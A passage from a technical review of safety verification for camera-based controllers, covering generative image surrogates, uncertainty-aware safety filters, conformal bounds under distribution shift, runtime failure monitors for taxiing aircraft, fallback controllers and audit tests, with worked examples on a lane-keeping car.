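The new set is 48% smaller than that of Alanwar and colleagues, whose method does not use the prior knowledge about the model, and 24% smaller than that of Zhang and colleagues, whose method does. Most of the reduction comes from the model set, because the noise set is deliberately refined only modestly. In a separate test, the reachable set shrank as data was added, then levelled off at a size determined by the irreducible noise.

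For the refined sets, the guarantee over $k$ steps is $1-(k+1)\delta$, or 99.5% for four steps. It uses a union bound because the same data determine both the model set and the noise set, so their errors may be related.

The method separates the two kinds of uncertainty during learning but combines them during propagation. At each step it truncates the Gaussian part at a chosen confidence level and adds the result as an ordinary set. The noise can then push in the same direction at every step, as in the adversarial treatment of the lane car. With the gain of 0.2 used earlier for this error, the lane car's bound for 1,000 frames at 99% confidence would again be about 1.6 m instead of 0.73 m. The propagation also allows the model to change within its set from step to step, which is conservative but sound.

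Modares and colleagues tested the method on a one-tenth-scale car, using motion capture to measure its position. They learned the sets from 261 samples pooled from three runs and checked them on a fourth. Coverage was 96.4%, 98.2% and 98.2% for targets of 90%, 95% and 99%. They conclude that the guarantee is met, although the last figure is slightly below its target. The shortfall may be chance, since a single miss in 55 steps would give 98.2%. They also found that sets learned from a single run were too optimistic, because disturbances differed between runs.

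### From learned dynamics to perception

When weights are bounded by their worst-case errors, the resulting error bound on a neuron's sum grows with the number of inputs. The mountain car's camera image has 240,000 pixels. If a neuron takes all of them as inputs, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, and every weight is uncertain by ±0.001, the neuron's sum can be off by up to 240. If the weight errors were independent and random with a standard deviation of 0.001, the sum would have a standard deviation of at most 0.49. Image networks usually start with neurons that take only small patches as input, which makes the first layer's bound far tighter, but the bounds still loosen from layer to layer.

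The methods also require a description of which inputs each state can produce. For learned dynamics, the state is the input, so an engineer can compute the ensemble's disagreement at every grid point before the vehicle moves. A perception ensemble gives its disagreement only for a particular image, but a reachability computation needs a bound for all the images the camera might record in each future state. Finding that bound again requires modelling the camera.

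Posteriors are also harder to approximate for image networks. Wicker and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on a network with a few hundred weights, but image networks often have millions, so engineers usually settle for a Gaussian fit, dropout or a small ensemble. In the point-mass experiment, the Gaussian fit understated the uncertainty, which nearly doubled the certified probability.

A cheaper way to use these methods is to leave the perception network alone and learn a small model of its error as a function of the vehicle's state. For the lane car, let the error be $v = b + cx + w$, with unknown constants $b$ and $c$ and random noise $w$. The steering rule then gives

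$$x_{next} = \big(1 - K(1+c)\big)\,x - Kb - Kw$$

This is a linear system with an unknown coefficient, an unknown constant input and noise, so probabilistic zonotopes apply to it directly. For a nonlinear error, an engineer could train a small Bayesian network or ensemble on recorded errors, with offset, heading and speed as inputs. This model would have as few inputs as in the experiments above, and $b$ stays constant throughout a run if the analysis keeps the model fixed.

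This error model describes only the conditions in which the engineer recorded the errors. The constant $b$ may differ between a bright morning and a wet evening, as the small car's disturbances differed between runs, so recordings from one day would give too narrow an interval for $b$. At the roadworks, $b$ jumps to 1.2 m at offsets where the model has plenty of data and its estimated uncertainty is low. The members of an ensemble that receives the image might give different predictions when the yellow line appears, but a model that receives only the offset cannot distinguish that road from any other.

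## Verifying controllers that act directly on images

The methods described so far bound the difference between an estimate and its true value, but an end-to-end controller produces no intermediate estimate. It is a single network that takes a camera image and outputs a steering angle or motor command. The command has no single correct value to compare it with either, because many steering angles may keep a car in its lane.

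One substitute is to bring the camera back into the analysis. An engineer trains a second network, the generator $G$, to produce the image that the camera would record in a given state, and feeds its output into the controller $C$. The loop becomes

$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k,\; C(G(x_k)))$$

Together, the two networks take a state and output a command, so a verifier can treat them as one controller with a handful of inputs instead of thousands of pixels. The computation includes any bad response by the controller to a correct image. The remaining error is the difference between the generated and real images.

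### Latent variables for the scene

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea to a simulated aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s. The network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading, but the analysis treats the network and the steering rule as one function, so it would work equally well without the estimates. The generator is a conditional generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network learns to generate images for a given state while another learns to distinguish them from real ones.

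The centreline is dashed, so the image also depends on how far along the runway the aircraft is, which the state does not include. The generator therefore has two extra inputs, called latent variables, which take random values between −1 and 1 during training. The generator learns on its own to use them for image details that the state does not determine, such as whether a dash is visible.

The analysis has four steps:

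1. Record 10,000 images along 200 m of runway in a flight simulator, reduce them to 8 × 16 pixels and train the generator. Then train a simpler network to copy it, because most verification tools could not handle the original architecture.
2. Divide the states into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells.
3. For each cell, compute the smallest and largest steering angle over all states in the cell and all values of the latent variables.
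4. Use these ranges to find every cell the aircraft can reach.

The result was a proof that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway stays on it if the initial heading error is reasonably small. For heading errors below 10°, the reachable set shrinks to a small region near the centre within 16 seconds.

The verifier allows the latent variables to take any values at every step, so it represents aleatoric variation as a set of possible images, without accounting for how often each occurs. The proof handles epistemic uncertainty by assuming that the generator can produce every image the camera might record. Katz and colleagues check this assumption with a recall metric. For each training image, they compute the distance to the closest image the generator can produce. A distance of 1 is equivalent to turning one white pixel black. Recall is the fraction of training images that are within a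 chosen distance of an image the generator can produce. They used the metric to identify a faulty generator that produced only views of the gaps between dashes.

However, it compares pixels, and a small difference in pixels can cause a large difference in steering. It also uses the training images, so it cannot reveal scenes missing from them. Katz and colleagues restricted the latent variables to ±0.8 for the proof because images near the edge of the original range had visible artefacts. This excludes 36% of the combinations used in training. Recall barely changed, which supports the decision, but they still based the range on how the images looked and not on how much a runway varies.

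### A generator without latent variables

Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*, remove the latent variables altogether. They argue that it is hard to choose a valid range for variables with no physical meaning, and that a wide range can make the reachable sets explode. Their generator maps each state to exactly one image. (They call it a world model, although it predicts only the current image and the equations of motion are known.) Training minimises

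$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,(\hat I_i - I_i)^2 + \lambda\,\big(C(\hat I) - C(I)\big)^2$$

where $I$ is the real image, $\hat I$ the generated one and $n$ the number of pixels. The weights $w_i$ are larger for pixels that matter to the controller, such as those of a dark pole against a bright background. The second term penalises generated images that lead to a different command. An earlier version of the paper tested this term on three benchmarks, where it reduced a 95% bound on the difference between real and surrogate trajectories by 9% to 24%. Because the term depends on the controller, an engineer who changes the controller should retrain the generator or at least check it again.

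The current version covers four benchmarks: balancing a pole on a cart, the mountain car, a pendulum and emergency braking. Geng and colleagues compared their generator with a conditional GAN, using the same verifier and starting boxes. With their generator, the reachable tubes were 2.0 to 637 times smaller, and the mean squared error of the generated images was 3.2 to 16.6 times lower.

They then examined why the tubes were still larger than the sets of simulated trajectories. The bounds on the generator and controller caused 36% to 62% of the excess width, depending on the benchmark, for starting boxes 1% as wide as the full starting set, and 83% to 96% for boxes 10% as wide. The rest came from the dynamics. Splitting the starting set therefore helps, and Geng and colleagues choose which variable to split by how strongly it affects the controller's actions, including later ones. The cart's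 velocity, for example, doesn't show in the current image but affects the cart's position in later ones. Within the time limit of 400 or 800 seconds, this left 1% of the starting set undecided for the mountain car, 4% for the pendulum, 8% for the cart and 56% for emergency braking.

Geng and colleagues state that these certificates hold only for the surrogate loop, in which the generator replaces the camera. They measured how closely the generator matches the camera, but the proof does not include a bound on the difference.

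### Does a deterministic generator lose the variation in the scene?

A deterministic generator loses hardly any image variation in these benchmarks. Geng and colleagues define the camera as a function of the state, so the same state always gives the same image. A GAN's latent variables add differences between images of the same state that the camera would never produce, which favours the deterministic generator in the comparison.

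On the runway, however, the same offset and heading can give an image with a dash or without one. A generator trained to minimize squared error learns the average of these images. If a pixel has brightness 1 in half the images and 0 in the other half, the generated brightness is 0.5, which produces a half-visible dash that no camera records. If the error gave dark pixels nine times as much weight, the generated brightness would be 0.1.

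For the lane car, this could hide an error completely. Suppose an end-to-end controller steers as if the car were 0.3 m too far left in half of all glare images and 0.3 m too far right in the other half. The second loss term is smallest when the generated image leads to the average command, and the two errors average to zero. The surrogate car then settles at the lane centre, while glare that lasts several seconds can push the real car almost 0.3 m from the centre.

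A deterministic generator omits aleatoric variation wherever the state does not determine the image. If the cause of the variation is known, an engineer can make it a state variable, as with the distance along the runway. For other causes, the engineer can either add latent variables, whose range is hard to justify, or separately bound the difference between the surrogate and reality.

### A safety filter that avoids unfamiliar situations

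Both generators need known equations of motion and a short list of state variables. A robot pulling a block out of a wooden tower has neither. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) therefore uses a world model that learns its own state. An encoder compresses the camera images into a vector $\xi$, a dynamics network predicts the next vector from the current one and the robot's action, and a classifier $\ell(\xi)$ is negative if the vector represents a failure, such as a fallen tower.

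Reinforcement learning then approximates the Hamilton–Jacobi value function for these vectors, and the safety filter applies this function to the predicted outcome of each proposed action.

The filter works only if the world model's predictions are correct. In one example, a simulated car drove into a forbidden region that the training data did not include, and the model predicted that the car would reappear somewhere safe. A filter based on that prediction would have let the car continue.

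Seo and colleagues detect such predictions with an ensemble of $K$ networks. Each one predicts the next vector as a Gaussian distribution $p_k$, and the epistemic uncertainty is

$$u = H\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k p_k\Big) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k H(p_k), \qquad H(p) = -\log\int p(\xi)^2\,d\xi$$

Here $H$ is an entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The first term is the spread of the pooled predictions, and the second is the average spread of the individual ones, which represents aleatoric uncertainty. For two networks that predict a single number with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and means $\Delta$ apart, the formula becomes

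$$u = -\log\frac{1 + e^{-\Delta^2/(4\sigma^2)}}{2}$$

With $\Delta = 0.5$, $u$ is 0.69 for $\sigma = 0.1$, 0.12 for $\sigma = 0.5$ and 0.014 for $\sigma = 1.5$. The same disagreement gives a lower $u$ when the networks predict more noise. Seo and colleagues compare this measure with the variance between the networks' mean predictions. They label that variance total uncertainty, but by the law of total variance it is the epistemic part. Their measure differs from it mainly by scaling the disagreement by the predicted noise.

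They set the threshold $\epsilon$ by conformal calibration on held-out trajectories from the same source as the training data. For each trajectory, they find the level that $u$ exceeds in only a small, chosen fraction of steps. The threshold is a conformal quantile of these levels. With a chosen probability, $u$ stays below the threshold for all but that fraction of steps in a new trajectory from the same source.

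This guarantee limits false alarms but not missed detections, because the calibration data contain no unfamiliar situations. It also does not mean that most alarms are correct, although Seo and colleagues say that transitions above the threshold can be reliably classified as unfamiliar. If 1% of steps are unfamiliar, and all of them trigger alarms along with 5% of familiar steps, only 17% of alarms are correct.

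Finally, they add $u$ to the state and use the margin

$$\tilde\ell(\xi,u) = \min\{\, \ell(\xi),\; \kappa(\epsilon - u) \,\}$$

with a positive constant $\kappa$. The margin is negative if the robot has failed or if the uncertainty exceeds the threshold. The value function therefore treats an unfamiliar situation like a fallen tower, and the filter can act several steps before the robot reaches it.

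### Simulation and robot arm results

In the first test, a simulated car had to stay within 0.6 m of a centreline, and all 1,000 training trajectories were safe. The filter correctly classified 95% of the unsafe states and 93% of the safe ones. Using the variance between predictions instead was almost as good, with 97% and 88%. Raising the threshold by 0.3 had a larger effect, reducing the share of unsafe states classified correctly from 95% to 43%.

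In the second, a simulated Franka robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without toppling the top one. The table gives results for 1,000 starting conditions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Conservative Q-learning, without an uncertainty estimate | 63% | 33% | 4% | 2% |
| World model without uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
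| World model trained only on successes | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| Uncertainty from the largest predicted noise | 64% | 25% | 11% | 39% |
| Uncertainty from data density | 66% | 24% | 10% | 28% |
| Uncertainty from the variance between predictions | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| Uncertainty from the entropy formula | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

All four uncertainty measures reduced failures. Variance between predictions gave the fewest, although its two-percentage-point lead over the entropy formula is within sampling error. The arm finished far more often with the entropy formula. But one run in five still ended in failure, and the filter replaced more than a third of the actions.

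Seo and colleagues also tested a real Franka arm on the game Jenga, with 720 recorded trajectories, 90 of which were failures. Their filter let a human operator tilt and pull blocks carefully but corrected erratic movements. When the researchers replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower, it fell less often with their filter than with one that ignored uncertainty.

Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. It assumes a familiar starting situation and no visual distractions. Its value function ignores aleatoric uncertainty, so it optimises for the expected outcome instead of the worst one. Like single-network methods, the ensemble cannot react to anything the encoder discards, because it receives only the compressed vectors.

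### Bounding the commands when the camera moves

A narrower question is how much the controller's commands change when the camera shifts slightly, as it can from heat or a loose mount. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this for visuomotor policies, which are networks that turn images into robot arm movements.

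Propagating a set of images through a large image network is slow and gives loose bounds. Huang and colleagues keep that network fixed, compress its output to 32 numbers, and propagate a box around those numbers through the small network that computes the commands. They train the controller to imitate recorded demonstrations, with a penalty when the resulting range of commands is too wide.

They then measure the effect of camera shifts in simulation. For each of 200 starting situations, they draw one camera position at random, with up to 1° of rotation about each of three axes and up to 1 mm of displacement along each. Each situation's score is the largest change from the unmoved camera in any movement command over 16 recorded states. The 99% conformal bound is the second largest of the 200 scores.

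On a task of putting a bowl in a drawer, the new method gave a median bound of 0.111 in the policy's command units over three training runs. Ordinary fine-tuning gave 0.191, and training the network to respond consistently to shifted views gave 0.201. Training it on the worst changes that a search could find gave 0.138, but one of the three networks trained this way no longer met the required success rate of 85%. In a separate experiment on ten tasks, the new method met the requirement on three tasks, and a baseline trained with image augmentation met it on one.

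The guarantee comes from the sampled camera positions, not from the propagated box. The propagated range of commands was typically 16 times wider than the largest change found by a search inside the box. The box was also sometimes too small to cover the camera shifts in the test data. Huang and colleagues say that a proven link between camera positions and the box would bring the method closer to an end-to-end guarantee.

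Keeping the camera position fixed within each situation is realistic for a camera that has slipped and stays there. But the engineer does not know how far it has slipped, and the method represents this unknown amount by a uniform distribution. Camera positions in which all six coordinates exceed 54% of their limits make up 1% of that distribution, so the 99% guarantee could hold even if the bound failed for all of them.

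### From the surrogate to the real system

| Method | What the guarantee covers | Aleatoric uncertainty | Epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues | Safety for every image the generator can produce | Worst case over the latent variables | Excluded by assuming that the generator covers all real images |
| Geng and colleagues | Behaviour of the surrogate loop | Absent unless it is part of the state | Excluded by assuming that the generator matches the camera |
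| Seo and colleagues | A limit on false alarms in familiar conditions | Averaged | Estimated by an ensemble, with no limit on missed detections |
| Huang and colleagues | Change in commands after a small camera shift | Only as far as the recorded states include it | Uniform distribution for the camera shift, other causes excluded |

None of these guarantees covers the safety of a real vehicle or robot. For the generators, the missing piece is a bound on the difference between the two loops, and the earlier version of the paper by Geng and colleagues contained one. They ran the system with its camera and with the generator from the same starting state $x_0$, and recorded the largest difference between the two trajectories:

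$$S = \max_{k \le T}\, \|x_k - \hat x_k\|_1$$

The norm sums the absolute differences in all state variables. They took the 95% conformal quantile of $S$ over many starting states and enlarged the surrogate's final reachable set by that amount. If the enlarged set lies inside the goal, the real system should reach the goal too.

The starting states were divided into thousands of small cells, and a cell counted as successful if all 100 sampled runs from it reached the goal.

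| Benchmark | 95% bound on the difference | Successful cells certified without the bound | Successful cells certified with the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 0.093 | 85% | 13% |
| Mountain car | 0.022 | 96% | 94% |
| Pendulum | 0.049 | 93% | 65% |

No cell that failed this sampling test received a certificate, with or without the bound. The bound made the cart harder to certify because small differences grow quickly when a pole is falling. Applying the full bound to the pole's angle probably made this worse. The pole has to stay within 12° (0.209 radians), and the bound of 0.093 is 44% of that, although much of the 0.093 may come from differences in the cart's position or speed. Scaling each variable by its typical difference, as in the section on calibration, should give a tighter result.

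The 95% is also an average over all starting states, so it does not apply to the certified cells alone. At most 13% of the cart's cells received a certificate. If starting states are spread evenly, all of the permitted 5% of violations could fall in those cells, and 38% of the runs starting there could fail. An engineer can avoid this by choosing the cells first and then calibrating on new runs that start only in them.

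The engineer can also bound the difference between commands instead of trajectories. They record real images with their true states, compute $|C(I) - C(G(x))|$ for each, and calibrate a bound on the largest value per run. The verifier then adds a disturbance of up to that size to every command. For the lane car with a gain of 0.4, a difference of up to 0.04 m in each correction can move the car by at most 0.04 / 0.4 = 0.1 m, as a perception error of 0.1 m did. Each region of the state space can have its own bound.

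As in the section on calibration, random differences can cancel only when whole trajectories are compared. Either comparison restores the aleatoric variation that a deterministic generator leaves out, because the real images contain it. The command bound from Huang and colleagues could likewise enter the computation as a disturbance added to the commands given with an unmoved camera. The bound's recorded states would then have to include those that the robot reaches after its commands have changed.

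The safety filter has no surrogate state to compare with a true one, so the simplest check is to run the complete system and count failures. For the simulated block task, a 20% failure rate over 1,000 runs gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 22% on the failure probability.

Like the earlier calibrated bounds, these apply only to conditions similar to those in the recordings. Geng and colleagues used simulated images in place of real camera images, so their bound of 0.093 applies to the difference between a generator and a simulator. A bound for a physical cart would require new recordings.

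## Checking the certificate in deployment

Suppose a fleet of certified lane-keeping cars moves to a city with older road markings. The perception errors grow, but the proof and its stated probability don't change, so the engineer can't detect the problem from the certificate. The certificate assumes that errors occur about as often as they did in the old data, and the engineer can check this assumption with recordings from the new city before the fleet goes into service.

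### Comparing a new environment with the certified intervals

Peper and colleagues use an interval Markov model, which assigns an interval to each error rate in each tile of the state space. For a new environment, they compute the probability that the error rates there lie within the same intervals. If the rates do, the model already covers the new system, and the old safety probability still applies.

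The calculation is Bayesian. A Dirichlet distribution describes uncertainty about several probabilities that add up to 1, and has one parameter per error bin. Peper and colleagues start with every parameter at 1, which makes all combinations of rates equally likely. After $n_i$ new frames with an error in bin $i$, the posterior is

$$\mathrm{Dir}(1+n_1,\; 1+n_2,\; \dots,\; 1+n_K)$$

They draw many sets of rates from it. The confidence for the tile is the fraction of sets in which every rate lies within its interval.

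In the lane car's tile from the section on interval models, 92 small, 5 medium and 3 large errors in 100 frames gave intervals of 84.8–96.5%, 1.6–11.3% and 0.6–8.5%. If 100 frames from the new city contain the same numbers of errors, the posterior has the parameters 93, 6 and 4, and about 92% of the draws lie within all three intervals. Other recordings give the following results:

| New frames | Small / medium / large errors | Probability that all rates lie in their intervals |
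|---|---|---|
| 100 | 92 / 5 / 3 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 920 / 50 / 30 | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 9 / 1 / 0 | 18% |
| 100 | 80 / 12 / 8 | 5% |
| 100 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 6% |

A low value can therefore mean that the network is worse in the new city, that there are too few frames, or that the network is better there than before. The starting parameters also matter when data are scarce. Peper and colleagues use 11 error bins. In their example with 28 frames, the seven bins with no observed errors still get an expected rate of 2.6% each.

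Their theorem combines this check with the earlier verification. Let the posterior probability that the new system lies within the model be at least $1-\gamma$, and let the model's worst-case probability of safety be $1-\beta$. Then

$$\Pr\left[\,\Pr_{\tau}(\tau \text{ is safe in the new environment}) \ge 1-\beta\,\right] \ge 1-\gamma$$

(The printed theorem has the old environment in the inner probability, but the proof is about the new one.) The outer probability has a different meaning than in the original certificate, where $\alpha$ limited how often the procedure would give a false statement across many datasets. Here, $\gamma$ is a degree of belief based on one dataset and the chosen starting parameters.

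Peper and colleagues tested the check on their waypoint task by adding a constant offset to the agent's estimates. In four datasets from the familiar environment, the median confidence over all states was between 65% and 78%. In ten environments with offsets of 2.45 to 3 units, it was zero, so almost any threshold would have separated the two groups. But these were easy cases, because the offsets were larger than the 2-unit radius that the agent had to reach, and its success rate fell from 100% to between 2.5% and 50.5%. They left out smaller offsets because they could not tell clearly from the measured success rates whether those environments still fitted the model. They report no such comparison for the mountain car, the one system of their two that has a camera.

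The theorem also does not cover the median. It requires the rates in all states to lie in their intervals at once, but the median does not depend on how low the confidences are in the worse half of the states. If the yellow roadworks marking ruined perception in a tenth of the states, the median would hardly move. Peper and colleagues chose the median because states with few frames pull down the minimum, which they call conservative. But even the minimum overstates the probability that all states conform, which is the product of their confidences because the posteriors of different states are independent. With 100 states and a median of 78%, at least 50 states are at or below 78%, so the product is at most $0.78^{50}$, or about 4 in a million, even in an environment that has not changed.

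A sound alternative is to use the same recordings to draw error rates for all states together, compute the worst-case probability of safety for each draw, and report the share of draws in which that probability is at least $1-\beta$. A better network then raises the result instead of lowering it. Widening the intervals with a smaller $\alpha$ also raises the confidence, but it lowers the safety probability the model can guarantee.

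### Conformal bounds with an allowance for shift

A conformal bound loses its guarantee when new runs are not exchangeable with the calibration runs. Robust conformal prediction restores it for every new distribution within a stated distance of the old one. One way to state the distance uses two numbers. Every run's score may change by up to $\varepsilon$, and in addition a fraction $\rho$ of the runs may be replaced by runs with any score at all. The bound is then

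$$q = s_{(k)} + \varepsilon, \qquad k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha+\rho) \rceil$$

The replaced runs can lower coverage by at most $\rho$, so the engineer raises the calibration level by $\rho$. The engineer then adds $\varepsilon$ to the resulting threshold to account for the changed scores.

Suppose the largest error in a lane car's run follows the magnitude of a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.3 m, and the target is 95%. With $\varepsilon = 0$ and plenty of data, the bound grows as follows:

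| Replaced runs $\rho$ | Bound (m) | Fewest runs for a finite bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.59 | 19 |
| 2% | 0.65 | 33 |
| 4% | 0.77 | 99 |
| 4.9% | 0.99 | 999 |
| 5% or more | infinite | – |

An allowance of this kind may not protect the runs that have changed. If 3% of drives now pass the yellow roadworks marking and have an error of 1.2 m, setting $\rho$ to 3% gives a bound of 0.70 m. The 95% guarantee holds, but only because all of these drives count among the permitted failures. Covering them through $\varepsilon$ instead could require an $\varepsilon$ of 1.2 m, which would raise the bound for every drive to 1.8 m, twice the distance to the lane edge.

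The calibration data cannot supply $\varepsilon$ or $\rho$. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, acknowledge that nobody can know the size of a shift without prior knowledge, and try to make the allowance for it smaller. They assume that conditions vary with something the vehicle can measure, such as traffic density or visibility. They train a diffusion model (a network that generates samples by removing noise step by step) to learn how the distribution of prediction errors depends on that quantity. The vehicle measures the quantity, uses the model to generate new scores for the current conditions, and computes a conformal bound from them. The allowance then has to cover only the difference between the generated scores and real ones.

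They estimate this difference from a few real trajectories in the current conditions, or from a formula based on how well the diffusion model predicts the noise in held-out data. For conditions without data, they pool data from the most similar known conditions.

Rahaman and colleagues studied errors in predicting where other road users will go, not perception errors. In their simulation, a vehicle had to pass two others in a corridor, with a coverage target of 90%. The team created ten environments with increasing shifts and trained the diffusion model on every second one. When the vehicle planned its whole route at the start, calibrating on the old data led to frequent safety violations, and calibrating on generated scores without an allowance led to some. With either estimate of the allowance, coverage met the target in all ten environments, with almost no safety violations. Replanning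 at every step prevented many collisions even where the bounds failed.

Their formula limits a root-mean-square distance between the generated and real scores, but the experiments use the allowance as a limit on the largest change. If 1% of the scores change by 1 m and the rest stay the same, the root-mean-square distance is 0.1 m and the largest change is 1 m, so a small root-mean-square distance doesn't justify a small allowance. Generating 500 to 1,000 scores and planning took up to half a second per step, but each simulated step lasted an eighth of a second.

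An engineer could adapt the method to perception by measuring rain or brightness and learning how the errors depend on them. The method would then handle both kinds of uncertainty for the changes it measures. A brightness sensor does not detect yellow paint, so the engineer would still have to assume an allowance large enough to cover the epistemic error the paint causes.

### Detecting images that lead to failure

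Some changes appear only once the vehicle is driving. One line of work on aircraft taxiing trains a monitor on how each image affects the aircraft's safety, instead of having it raise an alarm whenever the network is uncertain. It does this because some perception errors are harmless, and even a small error can be dangerous in the wrong place.

Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, approximated the backward reachable tube of a camera-based aircraft controller, which is the set of states from which the aircraft will leave the runway. They did this by rendering simulator images across the state space and recording the controller's commands. Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*, used the tube to label images, counting an image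 as a failure image if it was rendered from a state inside the tube. They trained a classifier on 240,000 labeled images from three runways, in the morning and at night, under clear and overcast skies. In the evening and on two new runways, the classifier flagged 90% to 97% of the failure images.

Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, replaced the grid computation with a DeepReach network that also takes the time of day and the cloud cover as inputs. They added a conformal guarantee on recall, the share of failure images that the monitor flags. They calibrated the alarm threshold on failure images alone, so that the monitor misses at most a fraction $\alpha$ of them. For a recall of 99.5%, the monitor had to flag every image to which the classifier gave a failure probability of at least 1.9%.

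The table shows results for images taken in the evening, a time of day absent from both the training and the calibration data. Accuracy is the share of all images that the monitor classified correctly.

| Runway | In training data | Recall, clear / overcast | Accuracy, clear / overcast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant County | yes | 99.5% / 98.3% | 90.5% / 94.8% |
| Atlanta | yes | 99.9% / 99.8% | 94.3% / 97.9% |
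| Eielson | yes | 99.2% / 98.7% | 98.8% / 98.9% |
| Newark | no | 98.1% / 98.8% | 89.0% / 91.1% |
| San Francisco | no | 99.9% / 99.9% | 72.3% / 70.1% |

Recall fell short of 99.5% in five of the ten cases. Chakraborty and colleagues did not expect the guarantee to carry over exactly, because the test images were not exchangeable with the calibration images. Recalibrating with images from the test conditions raised average recall to 99.5% but lowered average accuracy from 89.8% to 87.3%. At San Francisco, the monitor misclassified more than a quarter of the images, nearly always by raising a false alarm.

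Even without a shift, the guarantee applies to individual images rather than whole runs, and it depends on labels from a learned tube that has no proven error bound. Most of the misses were near the edge of the tube, where two almost identical images can have different labels. An aircraft that drifts into the tube crosses this edge first, so the alarm may come only when the aircraft is further inside and has less time left.

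Chakraborty and colleagues compared the monitor with the disagreement in an ensemble of five networks. The networks agreed on wrong estimates in one part of the state space, where the aircraft left the runway, and disagreed near the centre, where it was safe. A method that uses the network's sensitivity to its weights to detect images unlike the training data did better but still missed many failures. The paper presents the comparison as maps of the state space for a few thresholds and gives no recall figures for the other methods. The comparison is also somewhat unequal, because only the monitor learned from examples of failure.

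The monitor can predict failures poorly in conditions missing from those examples. One test runway had yellow lines that caused errors in the perception network, and the monitor predicted the resulting failures poorly because no training runway had yellow lines. For epistemic errors like this one, the monitor and the perception network can have the same gap in their training data. The predictions of an ensemble's members might still differ on the unfamiliar lines, so using both kinds of alarm is reasonable.

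### What to do after an alarm

The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) treats detection and recovery as equal parts of fault tolerance. To recover, the vehicle can switch to a fallback controller, continue with a wider error bound, or wait for a new analysis.

One fallback that Chakraborty and colleagues tested slows the aircraft by 0.01 m/s for every flagged image. It reduced the unsafe share of the state space from 25.8% to 14.8%. More than half of the original unsafe region remained, apparently because the aircraft brakes so slowly. At 25 images per second, stopping from 5 m/s takes 20 seconds and 50 m. An aircraft that points 10° towards the edge and doesn't turn moves 8.7 m sideways in that distance, and the runway's edge is 10 m from the centreline.

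A fallback is safe only from certain states, which the engineer has to compute separately. Suppose the lane car responds to an alarm by ignoring the camera and braking from 20 m/s at 5 m/s². It needs 40 m to stop. If its heading may be wrong by 1°, it can drift 0.7 m sideways over that distance, so the fallback keeps it inside the lane edge, 0.9 m from the centre, only if it starts within 0.2 m of the centre. In normal driving the car always stays within 0.1 m of the centre. But with a steering gain of 0.4, a single undetected frame with an error of 1.2 m can take it 0.54 m from the centre, where braking may no longer keep it in the lane.

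The monitor would have to detect the first wrong frame. Limiting each steering correction to 0.05 m relaxes this requirement, because the car is then still within 0.2 m after two missed frames. In general, the vehicle must still be in the fallback's safe set after the longest delay the monitor may need.

The fallback's sensors also need an error bound. In a second fallback, Chakraborty and colleagues replaced the camera's estimates with simulated satellite positioning whose noise had a standard deviation of 1 m and was independent in every frame. Real positioning errors can last for minutes, so they would not average out. Such errors might be acceptable on a wide runway but not for the lane car.

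Switching to a wider bound is quick if the engineer has prepared certificates for several bounds. But the alarm doesn't measure how large the error is, and for the lane car no certificate exists for an error of 1.2 m. Adaptive conformal methods adjust the bound after each observed miss, but Rahaman and colleagues point out that these methods guarantee coverage only on average over time. They also need the true value soon after each estimate, which a car with only a camera doesn't have.

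Recomputing the reachable sets took two seconds for the simplest taxiing problem described earlier and over 200 hours for the racing car. In most cases, then, the engineer can recompute them only after the vehicle has stopped and they have collected data under the new conditions.

In the slow-down fallback, the normal controller resumes after a single image that the monitor classifies as safe, so one missed failure image is enough to end the braking. Requiring several such images in a row would help against isolated misses, but not against a marking that the monitor never recognises.

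### An auditor's tests

In their survey of assumptions, Li and colleagues ask researchers to describe and test the limits of their systems' sensing and perception. An auditor with a finished certificate can do both without repeating the proof.

The auditor can begin by checking coverage separately for each region and condition. Suppose new test drives of the lane car give these results for a bound that should hold in 95% of drives:

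| Condition | Drives | Drives outside the bound | Observed coverage | Coverage is at least (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, day | 600 | 8 | 98.7% | 97.6% |
| Dry, night | 120 | 2 | 98.3% | 94.8% |
| Rain | 30 | 1 | 96.7% | 85.1% |
| Roadworks | 4 | 3 | 25.0% | 1.3% |
| All | 754 | 14 | 98.1% | 97.1% |

The bound passes easily when averaged over all driving conditions, but only dry daytime driving passes on its own. There are too few drives in rain to decide, and night driving narrowly misses for the same reason. The bound fails at roadworks, where even four drives are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that coverage is at most about 75%. The auditor should therefore ask for more data on rain, and for either a better network or a ban at roadworks.

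Closed-loop replay tests the whole system under conditions that the engineer left out of both training and calibration. The auditor needs a simulator or a test track for this, because the controller's steering changes what the camera records next, and recorded video can't reflect that. If a certificate guarantees 99% safe runs and 5 of 100 runs fail, the guarantee is almost certainly false under those conditions, since that many failures would occur in only 0.3% of such tests if the guarantee held. Supporting the 99% figure with 95% confidence takes 299 runs without a failure, or half an hour at the six seconds per simulated run that Chakraborty and colleagues report.

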